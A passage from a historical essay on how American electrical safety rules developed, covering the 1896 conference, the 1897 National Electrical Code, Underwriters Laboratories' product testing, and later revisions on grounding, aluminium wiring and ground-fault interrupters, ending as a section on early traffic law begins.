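According to the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules (1896), the delegates had five sets of rules in front of them, printed side by side. Three were American, from the electric companies, the National Board and the Factory Mutuals, and two were British, from the Board of Trade and the Phoenix. Earley instead counts five incompatible American codes by 1896. "Incompatible" is also too strong for the three American sets, since much of their text came from the code of 1890–91, though they differed on some important numbers.

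The conference met in New York on 18 and 19 March 1896. The 23 people present represented insurers, electric companies, telegraph and telephone companies, street railways, architects and manufacturers. They planned a permanent organisation in which manufacturers could take part in discussion but not vote on rules.

One dispute concerned the largest standard wire, nearly half an inch thick. The electric companies and the Factory Mutuals allowed it to carry 175 amperes, while the National Board allowed 218. According to Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured how wires heat up, the lower limit followed a British engineers' rule of 1888 that a wire should get no more than 18°F hotter than its surroundings. The higher limit allowed a rise of about 25°F. Kennelly considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which was possible up to about 122°F. In a room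 at 86°F, the current could therefore heat the wire by 36°F. Both limits were cautious by this standard, and the stricter one made customers pay for more copper.

Kennelly and a General Electric delegate proposed that the code state a permitted temperature rise and derive the currents from it. This would have been a performance standard. Kennelly objected that a bare list of currents left the reader without a reason for any of them.

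Other objections were about money. Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned that if the standards were too high "it will stagnate the whole business", as he believed the Board of Trade had done in London. London was a poor example, because British critics of the Board's regime mainly blamed the purchase clause in the Electric Lighting Act, and the Board's latest limit for wires, a temperature rise of 30°F, was looser than either American limit.

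Alfred Stone, who represented the architects, had a better case. Insurers required electricians to run concealed wires through insulated tubes called conduits, and only two or three patented products qualified. Stone said the cost was almost prohibitive and kept many people from wiring their buildings. He wanted to put well-insulated wire in ordinary iron pipe. Several delegates agreed. Brophy had tested the patented tubes and found their insulation much worse than that of the wire inside them. Harrison Smith, from the electric companies, cited the Dakota, a New York apartment house where twelve-year-old wiring in plain zinc tubes was still working.

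Merrill, who had recently started the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, did not accept the survival of old wiring as proof that it was safe. He knew of two high-voltage wires in New Jersey that had hung under the same metal staples for eight years, and nobody would call that good construction. He also said insurers recorded more burnouts from current leaking into grounded metal than from any other single cause. Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, thought plain pipe would probably succeed but that "nothing but long experience" could settle the question.

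This exchange is good evidence for the critics of early standards. The insurers had required a particular kind of tube before anyone had enough experience to know whether its lining mattered, and the rule gave a few patent holders a protected market. The mistake could still be corrected, because the people who had imposed the requirement were present.

Delegates also complained about rules that made sense in general but failed in particular buildings. In St. Louis, inspectors insisted on glass or porcelain tubes where wires passed through brewery walls and floors, but workmen kept breaking the tubes. In Boston, electricians obeyed the rule requiring a shut-off where wires entered a building by putting switches in cellars that firemen could not reach. Brophy admitted he was probably responsible for the wording of that rule.

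C. H. Wilmerding, president of the electric companies' association, objected to frequent rule changes because his members often had to throw out stock that a new version no longer allowed. Still, he accepted that "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years" and proposed a standing committee that could alter the code from time to time.

### The National Electrical Code of 1897

The conference left the drafting to a committee of seven. According to Earley, the draft went to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment before the committee settled the text. Delegates from nine national associations then voted unanimously to recommend it, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters published it as the *National Electrical Code* (1897).

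The one page of 1881 had become 72 rules. The table compares some of them with their predecessors.

| Subject | 1881 rules | 1897 code |
|---|---|---|
| Wire size | 50% more conductivity than calculated | A table of maximum currents for each size of wire |
| Basis for stricter rules | Kind of lamp, arc or incandescent | Type of circuit and voltage, with divisions at 300 and 3,000 volts |
| Indoor wires near metal pipes | 8 inches apart | At least 1 inch apart, with a fixed insulator between |
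| Wires through walls and floors | A method approved by the inspector | Fireproof, non-absorbent insulating tubes, such as glass or porcelain |
| Excess current from a generator | No rule | A fuse or equivalent device on each lead of a constant-voltage machine |
| Equipment other than lighting | None | Motors, trolley wires, storage batteries and others |

Some requirements became looser as experience and materials improved. The required gap between indoor wires and pipes shrank from 8 inches to 1, as long as something solid held them apart. For the largest standard wire with rubber insulation, the committee chose a limit of 210 amperes, close to the National Board's higher limit. The wire would run roughly 26°F above room temperature at that current, compared with 18°F at 175 amperes, because heating rises with the square of the current. With a weatherproof covering, the same wire could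 carry 312 amperes.

The committee kept a list of currents and did not adopt the temperature rule that Kennelly had favoured. It explained that the lower column was meant to preserve the rubber insulation, which heat slowly damages, and did not reflect a fear that the insulation would catch fire.

The change from classifying by lamp type to classifying by voltage mattered more for the code's long-term usefulness. In 1881 the insurers treated arc lamps as the dangerous kind, and lamp type was a reasonable guide to voltage while nearly all electricity went to two types of lamp. That distinction didn't cover streetcars or factory motors, but a rule based on voltage could apply even to machines not yet invented.

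Voltage was also an imperfect guide. At the conference, Jones pointed out that telegraph lines commonly ran at 300 to 400 volts but carried so little current that a person could touch one safely. Boston had dealt with this by making a separate class for circuits with very small currents. Crocker asked whether the 300-volt limit should be raised, because engineers were considering lighting systems with 200 volts on each of two sides, 400 in all, which would put ordinary lamps in the high-voltage class. Other delegates doubted that the switches and fittings on sale were good enough, and the committee left the limit at 300 volts.

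The drafters also gave inspectors more room for judgement. For example, if a generator was too heavy to insulate from the floor, an inspector could permit an exception in writing, provided the owner permanently grounded its frame. Such exceptions solved some of the problems caused by inspectors who applied the rules too literally, but they also meant that the same installation might pass in one city and fail in another.

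The code was still not law, and insurers continued to rely on private pressure. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to put two clauses in every wiring contract. One required the electrician to follow the National Electrical Code, and the other allowed only fittings from the companies' approved list, which they revised every three months.

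## Underwriters Laboratories and the testing of electrical products, 1894–1920s

An inspector visiting a newly wired building in 1897 could see whether the wires were far enough apart and whether there was a fuse wherever the National Electrical Code required one, but not whether the fuse would melt at the right current or how long the rubber on the wires would last. Brearley (1923) explains in *A Symbol of Safety* that the average inspector had no time, laboratory or training for such tests.

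The insurers dealt with this by publishing a list of approved fittings, so inspectors no longer had to judge switches by eye. In the 1899 edition of the code, the National Board of Fire Underwriters advised that "only approved fittings should be used" and referred electricians to a supplement, revised quarterly, that named them. A manufacturer whose product was missing could apply for special approval, which the Board promised to give freely if the device proved reliable. A small laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, did much of the testing. It now also has a standard for AI products, UL 3115.

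### From the Chicago fair to a test bench

William Henry Merrill, the insurance engineer who argued about conduits at the 1896 conference, had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers and suggested that they set up a testing laboratory, but they turned him down.

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair lit by about 160,000 electric lamps. The builders had run miles of wire close to walls of plaster and jute, a fibre that burns easily, and the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. Chicago's underwriters brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring. His inspections were at least part of the reason the insurers issued policies, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history. Some electrical fires still broke out, though UL Research Institutes' *Our History*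 states that none was major.

Equipment makers Merrill had met at the fair began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. With money from two insurers' associations, he took a room above a fire patrol station and spent about $350 on measuring instruments and furniture.

Merrill signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, on an asbestos paper sold as insulation. The manufacturer claimed that it would neither burn nor absorb water. Merrill could not make it burn, but it did soak up water, so he concluded that it was not an insulating material. An inspector looking at the dry paper in a finished building could not have known that it absorbed water.

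The test covered only the hazards Merrill had in mind. Inhaled asbestos fibres later proved deadly. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, but argues that the material also saved many lives from fire.

In 1895 Merrill and his few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. They completed 1,000 tests in their first five years and published their first list of approved fittings in 1898, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

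### From a sample to a label

By the early 1920s, a manufacturer who wanted a label began by describing the device and sending as many samples as the laboratory asked for. The engineers often pointed out weaknesses at this stage so the manufacturer could correct them before the full test.

They then tried to make the samples fail. "We give it hell," one engineer said. They tested products under normal conditions and under some that were improbable but possible. For electrical goods, they checked whether the device suited its purpose, how strong it was, whether its insulation held, whether it overheated, and whether current could jump across a gap and start a fire. In 1916 the tests took a month on average, and about half of all products passed.

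The engineers' report went to a council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, who had to accept its conclusions before the laboratory would list the product. An engineer then visited the factory to see whether it was ready for regular production. The laboratory wrote a handbook of checks for its local inspector and gave the manufacturer a copy. The manufacturer received no labels until the first batch had passed these checks.

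Inspectors then returned regularly, sometimes without warning. The manufacturer could not change the product, even to improve it, without consulting the laboratory. This rule slowed improvements a little, but without it the label would soon have appeared on versions of the product nobody had tested.

Merrill defended the factory visits in a 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012). He called it a fallacy to judge a factory's whole output from tests on one sample. By then 60% of the laboratory's work took place outside its own buildings. Its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries, and manufacturers had used 40 million labels in the past year, up from 30 million the year before. In some industries the laboratory also collected products that had been in use for a long time, retested them,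 and compared their defects in monthly reports.

Brearley describes a manufacturer with twelve plants under the label service who thought these visits unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than the laboratory's. The laboratory's inspectors found that some plants were ignoring his instructions and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. It took him three years to correct all the problems. The laboratory commissioned Brearley's book, so such stories favour it, but this one is easy to believe.

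### Testing a lamp socket

The 1899 code contains a detailed standard for lamp sockets, including those with a small key for switching the lamp on and off. When a switch opens, the current briefly jumps the gap and burns a little metal off the contacts, so a socket can work perfectly when new and become dangerous after a few years.

To meet the standard, a socket had to switch a current of one ampere at 220 volts on and off 6,000 times before failing. At two or three times a minute, the test took 33 to 50 hours. A household that used a lamp once a day would take more than sixteen years to switch it that many times. An ordinary lamp of the time took about half an ampere at 110 volts, so the test also used about twice the usual current and twice the voltage. However, it could not reproduce the effects of years of damp and dust.

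The switching test was a performance standard, but much of the rest was a design standard. A brass shell had to be at least 0.013 inches thick, with an insulating lining at least 1/32 inch thick. The code allowed other shell materials if they were as stiff and strong as brass. But apart from the lining, the insulating parts inside had to be porcelain, and the code mentioned no equivalent. Under that wording, a manufacturer could use a better metal for the shell at once but had to wait for a new edition or ask for special approval before using a better insulator.

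### Why manufacturers took part

No law required manufacturers to submit their products for testing, but their customers pressed them to do so. City and insurance inspectors looked for approved goods, so contractors preferred to install them and wholesalers preferred to stock them. The label also protected careful manufacturers from competitors who could make a similar-looking switch more cheaply by using poor insulation.

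Brearley describes an auction of electrical goods in Brooklyn in early 1922. A case of receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer assured bidders that they were approved. The buyer then found they were not on the laboratory's list. The auctioneer had to take them back and could get only $4 a hundred when he resold them. This was only one auction, but a witness described most of the bidders as "the cheapest kind of dealers", who might have been expected to care least about approval.

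Better evidence comes from a lawsuit in which neither side had reason to flatter the laboratory. In 1915 Ezra McDowell ordered insulating joints, which separated an electric light fixture from the gas pipe that supported it. According to his lawyers' brief in the New Jersey Court of Errors and Appeals' *Ezra O. McDowell vs. Hemming Manufacturing Company*, the laboratory approved a sample in February 1916 and authorised labels, but Hemming put its workers on more profitable orders. It later offered to make only an earlier version of the joint, but pointed out that this would be useless to McDowell without the laboratory's approval.

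McDowell was in a hurry because he expected insulating joints to go out of use soon. His first samples reached the laboratory in September 1915, five months before the approval. A change of material may have caused some of that delay, but even a few months of testing was a real disadvantage for a product with a short future.

### Who paid the laboratory

For its first two decades, the laboratory was funded by the National Board of Fire Underwriters and by manufacturers. George Babb, the Board's president, described the arrangement in a 1912 address reprinted by Schulte (2011) in *Fire Protection History-Part 49*. The Board had paid for the buildings and equipment and received no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid the operating costs of testing and labelling their own products. The laboratory separated financially from the Board in 1917 and relied on manufacturers' fees from then on.

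Underwriters Laboratories depended on the companies whose products it judged, which gave it a reason to please them. Manufacturers paid for a test whether the product passed or failed, which reduced that incentive. But they also paid for the label service, which only approved products needed, so each approval could bring in continuing business. Label use grew from 50 million in all of 1915 to 50 million a month in 1922.

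Manufacturers could also tempt individual engineers. One manufacturer was so pleased when his device passed that he gave each of four engineers a watch worth a thousand dollars. The engineers handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back after what Brearley calls a stormy hour.

Insurers were the main safeguard against lax approvals because they sat on the councils and the laboratory's board, and their companies would have to pay for fires caused by bad products. As with overhead wires, however, fire insurers had little reason to worry about fatal shocks. The Workmen's Compensation Service Bureau (1914) announced an agreement under which the laboratory would also inspect machines and appliances for danger to life. This also gave insurers who paid for workplace injuries a say in the testing.

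### Complaints that the tests were too strict

The manufacturers who fought the laboratory mostly thought it too strict. Babb reported in 1912 that makers of rubber-covered wire had reached an agreement with it after five years of argument. Several makers of fire hose were still negotiating then. One of them, the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, had sued the National Board in December 1911, alleging that the Board was a monopoly in restraint of trade and had damaged the company's business. Babb said the Board had never been involved in any lawsuit before.

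The hose maker's complaint deserves to be taken seriously, whether or not its hose was good, because a company that failed to get the label could lose much of its market and had few places to appeal, even though the law didn't require the label. Concern about such disputes also contributed to the financial separation of 1917. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wanted to keep the Board out of the laboratory's lawsuits, while Merrill wanted to free the laboratory from what outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

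Before about 1904, manufacturers made enclosed fuses in many sizes and shapes, and one company's fuses did not fit another's holders. The insurance inspectors' association then adopted a standard set, which Lacount (1905) presented to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in *Standardization of enclosed fuses*. A speaker in the *Discussion on "Standardization of Enclosed Fuses"* (1905) estimated that the standard had cut the number of types by about nine tenths in a year. Customers could now replace a blown fuse with one of any make.

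The Economy Fuse & Manufacturing Company soon challenged this system with a refillable fuse, in which the user replaced only the melted metal strip and kept the case. It was cheaper to use, but a careless owner could fit a strip that was too thick and lose the protection. The company took the laboratory to court, and the dispute led to a report of some 200 pages from the federal Bureau of Standards. The report, *Investigation of cartridge-inclosed fuses* (Brooks, Canada and colleagues, 1916), compared the fire and accident hazards of the Economy fuse with those of approved fuses. Within a few years manufacturers were advertising refillable fuses that the laboratory had approved, so the original standard did not permanently exclude the new design. Buyers may have waited longer than necessary for a cheaper fuse, or the manufacturers may have used the time to make it safer.

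As with the insurers' wiring rules, there is no good count of the fires the laboratory prevented. Brearley's claim that its staff saved thousands of lives a year can only be a guess. By 1923 the laboratory had examined more than 35,000 makes and styles of electrical appliance, but that figure does not show how much its work reduced fires or deaths.

### Where the dates fall on the adoption curve

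The table shows the share of American homes that had electricity at each of the laboratory's main dates, estimated from the logistic curve fitted earlier. The values before 1907 are rough, but all are clearly below the 10% limit for an early rule.

| Year | Event | Estimated share of homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | First test report | 1.4% |
| 1898 | First list of approved fittings | 2.4% |
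| 1903 | First standard of its own | 5% |
| 1906 | Label service | 7% |
| 1926 | First electric iron on the list | 55% |

Sources differ by about a year on when the label service began. Brearley gives 1906, but Merrill said in 1914 that it had begun nine years earlier, in about 1905.

The 1903 standard covered tin-clad fire doors, not electrical products. Builders used the doors mainly in warehouses, schools and hospitals, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023), which also describes the standard. The laboratory could test electrical fittings against the specifications in the National Electrical Code, so it was testing sockets and switches years before it published a standard of its own.

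By Wernick's account, the electric iron went on sale in 1912 and quickly became popular, although early models often started fires when people left them switched on. The laboratory did not list an iron until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. Its refusal to list earlier models had not kept them out of homes, because anyone could buy an unapproved iron and plug it in without the inspection a contractor faced when installing an unapproved switch.

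## Revising the electrical code as household use changed, 1907 to today

Early electric irons usually drew power from circuits designed for lamps. In most homes, electricians had wired only for fixed lights on the walls and ceilings (Oregon History Project, *Woman Irons in Electrified Kitchen, c. 1940*). Few rooms had outlets, so some makers gave their irons and Christmas lights screw plugs that fitted a lamp socket (Dini, 2006, *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.*).

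Six of the largest manufacturers agreed on standard plugs and outlets in 1917, and appliance sales grew quickly in the 1920s. By the end of that decade, about 60% of American households had an electric iron, 28% had a vacuum cleaner and 20% had a washing machine. Only about 68% of homes had electricity, so nearly nine in ten electrified homes had an iron.

### What appliances did to lighting circuits

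*Electrical Fire Hazards* (Day, 1918), by a Boston insurance inspector, listed nine things that a household might run from one outlet, including a toaster, a broiler, a heater and a sewing machine. The largest fuse allowed on an ordinary household circuit was 10 amperes. At 110 volts this gave 1,100 watts, enough for twenty of the 55-watt lamps in Day's example. *Safety for the Household* (1918), by the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, said that a single socket could rarely supply an iron and a toaster together safely.

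When a fuse blew, people often put in a bigger one, sometimes on the advice of whoever had sold them the appliance. Others bridged the gap with a hairpin or a coin, and Day had found dimes in fuse holders. In one building wired for 16-candlepower lamps, someone had installed 150-candlepower lamps and replaced the 10-ampere fuses with 30-ampere ones, which allowed nine times as much heat in the wires before a fuse blew. The resulting fire caused $8,000 in damage.

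Appliances also brought electricity within people's reach. Cords wore through with bending, and a loose strand could touch the metal case of an appliance or the brass shell of a lamp socket. Anyone who then held the metal while touching a tap or standing on a wet floor completed a circuit to earth. The Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) describes a man who died in 1913 while feeling for a lamp in his garage. The cord was badly worn and the floor was wet. The electric company concluded that the voltage could not have exceeded 110.

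Fire losses from electricity were still fairly small. A later edition of the Bureau of Standards' *Safety for the Household* prints insurers' figures for 1919–23, in which electricity caused 4.8% of losses in mainly urban dwellings and defective chimneys and flues caused 11.5%. But another 31% of losses had unknown causes. If electricity caused the same proportion of those losses as of the others, its share of all losses was about 7%.

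### How the code kept up

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, took over the National Electrical Code in 1911. Its electrical committee revised the code every two years after inviting comments. By 1920 the committee had 31 members and the code had 99 rules, up from 72 in 1897. According to NEMA, the electrical manufacturers' association, the 1920 edition added overload protection for motors and a rule on elevator wiring. The next edition dropped the rules for ships and electric streetcars.

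The rules on outlets show the committee following household use, some way behind. The dates and distances in the table come from Dini.

| Edition | Outlets in the main rooms of a home |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Recommended: no point on a wall more than 15 feet from an outlet |
| 1935 | Required: at least one outlet in each room |
| 1937 | Required: no point more than 10 feet from an outlet |
| 1940 | Required: one outlet for every 20 feet around the room |
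| 1956 | Required: one outlet for every 12 feet |
| 1959 | Required: no point along the floor line more than 6 feet from an outlet |

All of these rules came late, since more than half of homes had electricity before 1933. The committee was equally slow to deal with coins in fuse holders. Starting in November 1941, 23 years after Day described the problem, it required new installations to use holders that a coin could not bridge and that would not accept a fuse with too high a rating. The new fuse was called Type S after Fred Squires, an inspector who had spent years persuading the committee to require it.

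As the code grew, its writers had to reorganise it. In 1937 they put the general rules in the first four chapters and the rules for special buildings, equipment and conditions in the next three. The rules in those three chapters could amend the general ones. Johnston explains in *Origin Story* (2020) that the writers wanted to reduce repetition and leave room for growth. Specialist panels later took over the chapters, under a committee that checks their work for consistency.

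The code becomes law when a state, county or city adopts it, and local inspectors enforce it. In 1918 the Bureau of Standards reported that cities had promptly adopted each revision, which then came every two years. Revisions now come every three years, and the code is the most widely adopted set of rules for electrical installations in the United States, according to *What Is a GFCI?*, a Consumer Product Safety Commission fact sheet. Because each place adopts new editions on its own schedule, a new house in one town may have protection that an identical house in the next town lacks.

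### A second code for injuries

The fire insurers' code contained some rules that also prevented shocks, but there were no generally accepted construction rules to protect life. Few electric companies had printed safety rules for their workers. In 1913 the Bureau of Standards, with authority from Congress, began to prepare a safety code. Its engineers feared that the states would otherwise write conflicting rules, as rival groups of insurers had done before 1897.

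The Bureau of Standards first offered to add its rules to the fire code. The NFPA's representatives preferred two separate codes, according to the Bureau's *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915). Separate codes were simpler to draft, and many of the officials who would enforce one had nothing to do with the other. A state utilities commission, for instance, cared about overhead lines but not factory wiring. The new code covered power stations, outdoor lines, equipment inside buildings and the conduct of electrical workers.

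The Bureau of Standards was unusually cautious about imposing its electrical safety code. It marked the 1915 draft "not for adoption", and more than a hundred people spent two weeks going through it at a conference in New York that autumn. Some critics wanted overhead wires to hang with less sag than the draft allowed. Bureau engineers measured lines in 15 cities and found that the average sag agreed well with the Bureau's tables. The Bureau's *National Electrical Safety Code* (1916) was still only for trial use. Companies were to comply as far as they reasonably could and report what did not work, and the Bureau would then revise the rules before anyone made them strictly binding.

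On the logistic curve, about 23% of homes had electricity in 1916, so by that measure the safety code was neither early nor late. But it came very late for people exposed to overhead wires, which had killed John Feeks above a Manhattan street 27 years earlier.

### Grounded circuits and grounded outlets

Grounding means connecting something to the earth, usually through a metal water pipe. If a high-voltage line outside falls against a house's supply wires, having one wire of the household circuit grounded protects people indoors by limiting how far the voltage can rise. In one of the 1913 accidents on the Bureau's list, a 2,300-volt wire had crossed the supply to a house, and a young woman who reached for the bathroom light was so badly burned that she lost both hands.

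New York's fire insurers had condemned this kind of grounding as dangerous in the early 1890s, and others suspected that the Edison companies only wanted to save copper. The argument lasted more than a decade. The code recommended grounding household circuits in 1903 and required it for the common types in 1913, which almost completely reversed the insurers' original position.

Grounding one wire of a circuit does not protect people from a faulty appliance, because the other wire stays at about 110 volts relative to every tap and damp floor in the house. If that wire touches the case of a washing machine, the machine may keep working normally, but someone who touches the case and a pipe together can get a shock. A third wire connecting the case to the ground prevents this, because a fault then sends a large current through that wire and blows the fuse.

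The Bureau of Standards described a grounding wire in 1918, when cords that contained one were barely on sale. The code first required three-prong outlets in 1947, and only for laundries. It extended the rule in 1956 to basements, garages, outdoor areas and other places where people might stand on the ground, and in 1962 to all ordinary household circuits. *Sometimes It Pays To Complain* (Ode, 2020) traces the 1962 change to homeowners who got shocks when they reached across a washing machine to turn on the water, because rubber hoses had electrically isolated the machine from the pipes.

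General protection came 44 years after the Bureau published the idea. It is hard to say how many people died because of the delay. IECI's yearly totals begin in 1968, when 1,048 people in the United States died of electric shock, and they do not separate deaths that a third wire would have prevented.

One exception in the code lasted far too long. After the Second World War, electric companies promoted electric ranges, but no ordinary household cable was thick enough to supply them. In 1947 the code let installers use a heavier type of cable and ground the range's frame through the wire that carried the return current. If that wire broke, the frame could become live. The committee allowed the same for clothes dryers in 1953 and did not end the exception for new circuits until 1996.

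### Aluminium wiring

In the mid-1960s copper was scarce and expensive, and builders turned to aluminium for ordinary household circuits. Until then they had mostly used it for heavy circuits, such as range and dryer circuits. Roughly 2 million homes built between 1965 and 1973 had aluminium wiring, according to the CPSC's *May Is National Electrical Safety Month*.

Aluminium wire carried current well enough, but its connections to outlets, switches and other wires could overheat. Aluminium forms an insulating oxide film in air and slowly deforms under the pressure of a screw. Both effects raise the resistance of a connection. At 15 amperes, a connection with a resistance of 0.1 ohm produces 22.5 watts of heat (I²R) inside a wall, about as much as a small soldering iron. The heat damages the connection further, and a fuse offers no protection because the current is normal.

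On 28 April 1974 two people died in a house fire in Hampton Bays, New York, which officials traced to an aluminium connection at an outlet. A survey for the CPSC found that homes built before 1972 with aluminium wiring were 55 times as likely as homes with copper to have at least one outlet connection in a "fire hazard condition". The CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011) defines this as sparks, charring, or cover-plate screws at 149°C (300°F).

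The surveyors counted dangerous connections, most of which may never have started a fire, so this figure does not mean that aluminium caused 55 times as many fires. They looked only at outlets, leaving out splices and permanently wired appliances, and collected no data on homes built after 1972.

Manufacturers began improving the alloy in aluminium wire in about 1972, and outlets and switches designed for the wire, marked CO/ALR, came into use in the early 1970s. Both changes came about seven years after builders adopted the wire. The CO/ALR devices performed better than ordinary ones, but some failed in laboratory tests that simulated normal use with the older wire.

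Millions of people still lived in homes with the original aluminium connections. The CPSC sued 26 manufacturers, asking a federal court to make them warn owners and repair the homes. While the case was pending, it complained of "delays inherent in the judicial process". In 2011 it was still advising owners to have the house rewired in copper or a short copper wire joined to every aluminium end with a special connector. One approved connector needs a tool that applies about 10,000 pounds of force.

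Aluminium wiring is evidence that a standard can become inadequate even after use has settled. The code was nearly seventy years old when builders turned to aluminium because copper was expensive. The change created a new hazard, although families were using their outlets much as they had before.

### Ground-fault circuit interrupters

A ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) switches off the power when some of the current is escaping to the earth, possibly through a person. It compares the current flowing out with the current coming back. In a healthy circuit the two are equal. If they differ by about 0.006 amperes, the device cuts the supply in a fraction of a second. (Ode (2013), in *Digging Into The Past*, gives the trip level as 4 to 6 thousandths of an ampere.)

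Fuses are far too insensitive for this job. If a person with wet hands has a resistance of 1,500 ohms, 120 volts would drive about 0.08 amperes through the body. That current can easily kill, but it is less than a hundredth of what a 15-ampere fuse will carry indefinitely. A GFCI would trip at less than a tenth of those 0.08 amperes. It cannot help someone who touches both wires of the circuit while insulated from the ground, because all the current then returns through the circuit as usual.

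The 1897 code could not have included such a threshold. There were no recognised studies of how the severity of a shock depends on current before the 1940s, according to Northwest Lineman College's *The Evolution of Personal Protective Grounding Part 1*. Charles Dalziel, an engineering professor at the University of California, did much of that research in the 1940s and 1950s, and manufacturers developed the GFCI from his ideas in the 1960s.

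The code first required a ground-fault circuit interrupter in 1968, for underwater lights in swimming pools. It extended the requirement to outdoor outlets in 1973, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978, kitchens in 1987, unfinished basements in 1990 and laundry sinks in 2005. (Some lists give 1971 for outdoor outlets, apparently because the rule appeared in that year's edition and took effect later.) The committee adopted the device quickly but took 37 years to extend it through the house. People had known for much longer that water and electricity were dangerous together. In 1918 the Bureau told householders never to touch an electric cord while in the bath.

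Deaths fell sharply. The figures below are annual averages from the Electrical Safety Foundation International's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| Deaths from electric shock per year | 1971–80 | 2011–23 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving consumer products | 491 | 41 | 92% |
| All others | 610 | 208 | 66% |
| Total | 1,101 | 249 | 77% |

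ESFI estimates that consumer-product deaths would be 1,118% higher without GFCIs. The recent average is 41 deaths a year, so this implies about 500 without GFCIs, almost exactly the level of the 1970s. The estimate therefore seems to attribute the entire fall to GFCIs. That overstates their effect, because in the same decades grounded outlets were spreading to more homes and appliances were becoming better insulated.

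Deaths that did not involve consumer products fell by two thirds, although household GFCIs could have prevented few of them. If consumer-product deaths had fallen at the same rate, there would now be about 167 a year, so something specific to consumer products prevents roughly another 126 deaths a year. GFCIs are a good candidate for much of that difference. The comparison is crude, partly because GFCIs on building sites also prevented deaths that did not involve consumer products. But the timing is consistent with GFCIs having an effect, since total deaths showed no clear decline between 1968 and 1977, when few homes had them.

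GFCIs can also fail without the household noticing, and the CPSC recommends testing them every month. Underwriters Laboratories tightened its GFCI standard in 2003 and 2006 to make the devices more reliable, according to the CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008).

### Why old houses change slowly

The code generally applies only to new buildings and major renovations. Opening the walls of a finished house is expensive, and lawmakers are reluctant to make millions of owners pay to replace wiring that was legal when they bought their homes. New rules therefore spread about as fast as builders add or replace homes. ESFI gives 1978 as the median year of construction for American homes, so more than four decades later, a rule from that year would have reached only about half of them through new construction.

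Old wiring can also become more dangerous when people change the house around it. In knob-and-tube wiring, the earliest common system, installers ran single wires on porcelain supports through open spaces in walls and attics, where the air carried away their heat. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, many owners blew loose insulation into those spaces. The insulation trapped the heat, and an overheated wire or a bad joint could ignite it. The wiring had met the rules of its day, and no later edition of the code could require owners to remove it.

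The CPSC once attributed more than 40,000 fires and an average of nearly 350 deaths a year to home wiring, and considered older homes the most vulnerable. It rewired four old houses to look for cheap improvements, and found that the GFCI was one because it works without a ground wire. The code lets an electrician replace an old two-prong outlet with a GFCI outlet marked "No Equipment Ground". This protects people from most fatal shocks without new cable in the walls.

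The Bureau of Standards had been stricter about existing equipment in 1915. It expected owners to make expensive alterations only to remove a serious danger. But grounding a machine's frame or putting a guard over live parts often cost no more on old equipment than on new, and in those cases the Bureau expected owners to do the work within a reasonable time.

### Whether the first rules or the revisions deserve the credit

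The 1897 code was right about the basic physics. Electricians still match the size of a wire to its current, insulate it, and protect it with a fuse or circuit breaker. These principles worked for toasters as well as lamps because a wire heats the same way whatever is plugged into it. If the code had been badly wrong about them, insurers and cities would probably have dropped it before anyone could improve it.

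A code left unchanged since 1897 would not have protected people from many of the electrical hazards that later appeared in their homes. It would never have required living-room outlets, grounded washing machines or ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs). Revision also let the committee abandon mistakes, such as the long resistance to grounded circuits. This evidence suggests that the revisions contributed more to the code's long life than the original rules did, although the original rules made the revisions possible.

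Although the committee met every two or three years to revise the code, for decades it did little about the shock hazard from appliances. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since nobody could require a GFCI before it was invented, but the delay in requiring three-prong outlets is much harder to excuse.

Revising a code also works only if the law is updated to match. The Bureau of Standards therefore asked states to adopt its safety code by administrative order, which an agency could amend, rather than by statute. A few states had already written electrical rules into statute, and in some, those older, weaker rules stayed in use and delayed the new code.

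By 2020 the electrical code had grown from 64 pages to 901, Earley reports, and more than 500 panel members and alternates worked on it, compared with 23 people at the 1896 conference. The 2020 edition extended GFCI protection to sump pumps and to outdoor equipment wired directly into the supply. The current edition, the fifty-seventh, is dated 2026.

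## Traffic law during the rise of car ownership, 1901–1935

American traffic law had no national model comparable to the National Electrical Code until 1926, when Americans had already registered 22 million vehicles. Each state and city wrote its own rules as cars appeared on its streets. The table lists the main rules with the Federal Highway Administration's vehicle total for each year.

| Year | Rule | Registered vehicles |
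|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Connecticut's speed law | 14,800 |
| 1903 | New York City's driving rules; first state licences for drivers | 32,920 |
| 1914 | Electric traffic signal in Cleveland | 1,763,018 |
| 1915 | Stop sign in Detroit | 2,490,932 |
| 1924 | First National Conference on Street and Highway Safety | 17,612,940 |
| 1926 | Uniform Vehicle Code for the states | 22,200,150 |
| 1928 | Model traffic ordinance for cities | 24,688,631 |
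| 1935 | National manual of signs and signals | 26,546,126 |

The share of households owning a car reached a tenth in 1915 or a little later, so rules made up to then count as early. The 1926 code and its successors probably count as late, since there were about seven automobiles for every ten households in 1926. The number of vehicles grew more than 500-fold between 1903 and 1924 but only by half between 1924 and 1935. Local governments made their rules during the fastest growth, and national bodies tried to reconcile those rules near the end of that period.

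### Speed limits and driving rules before 1920

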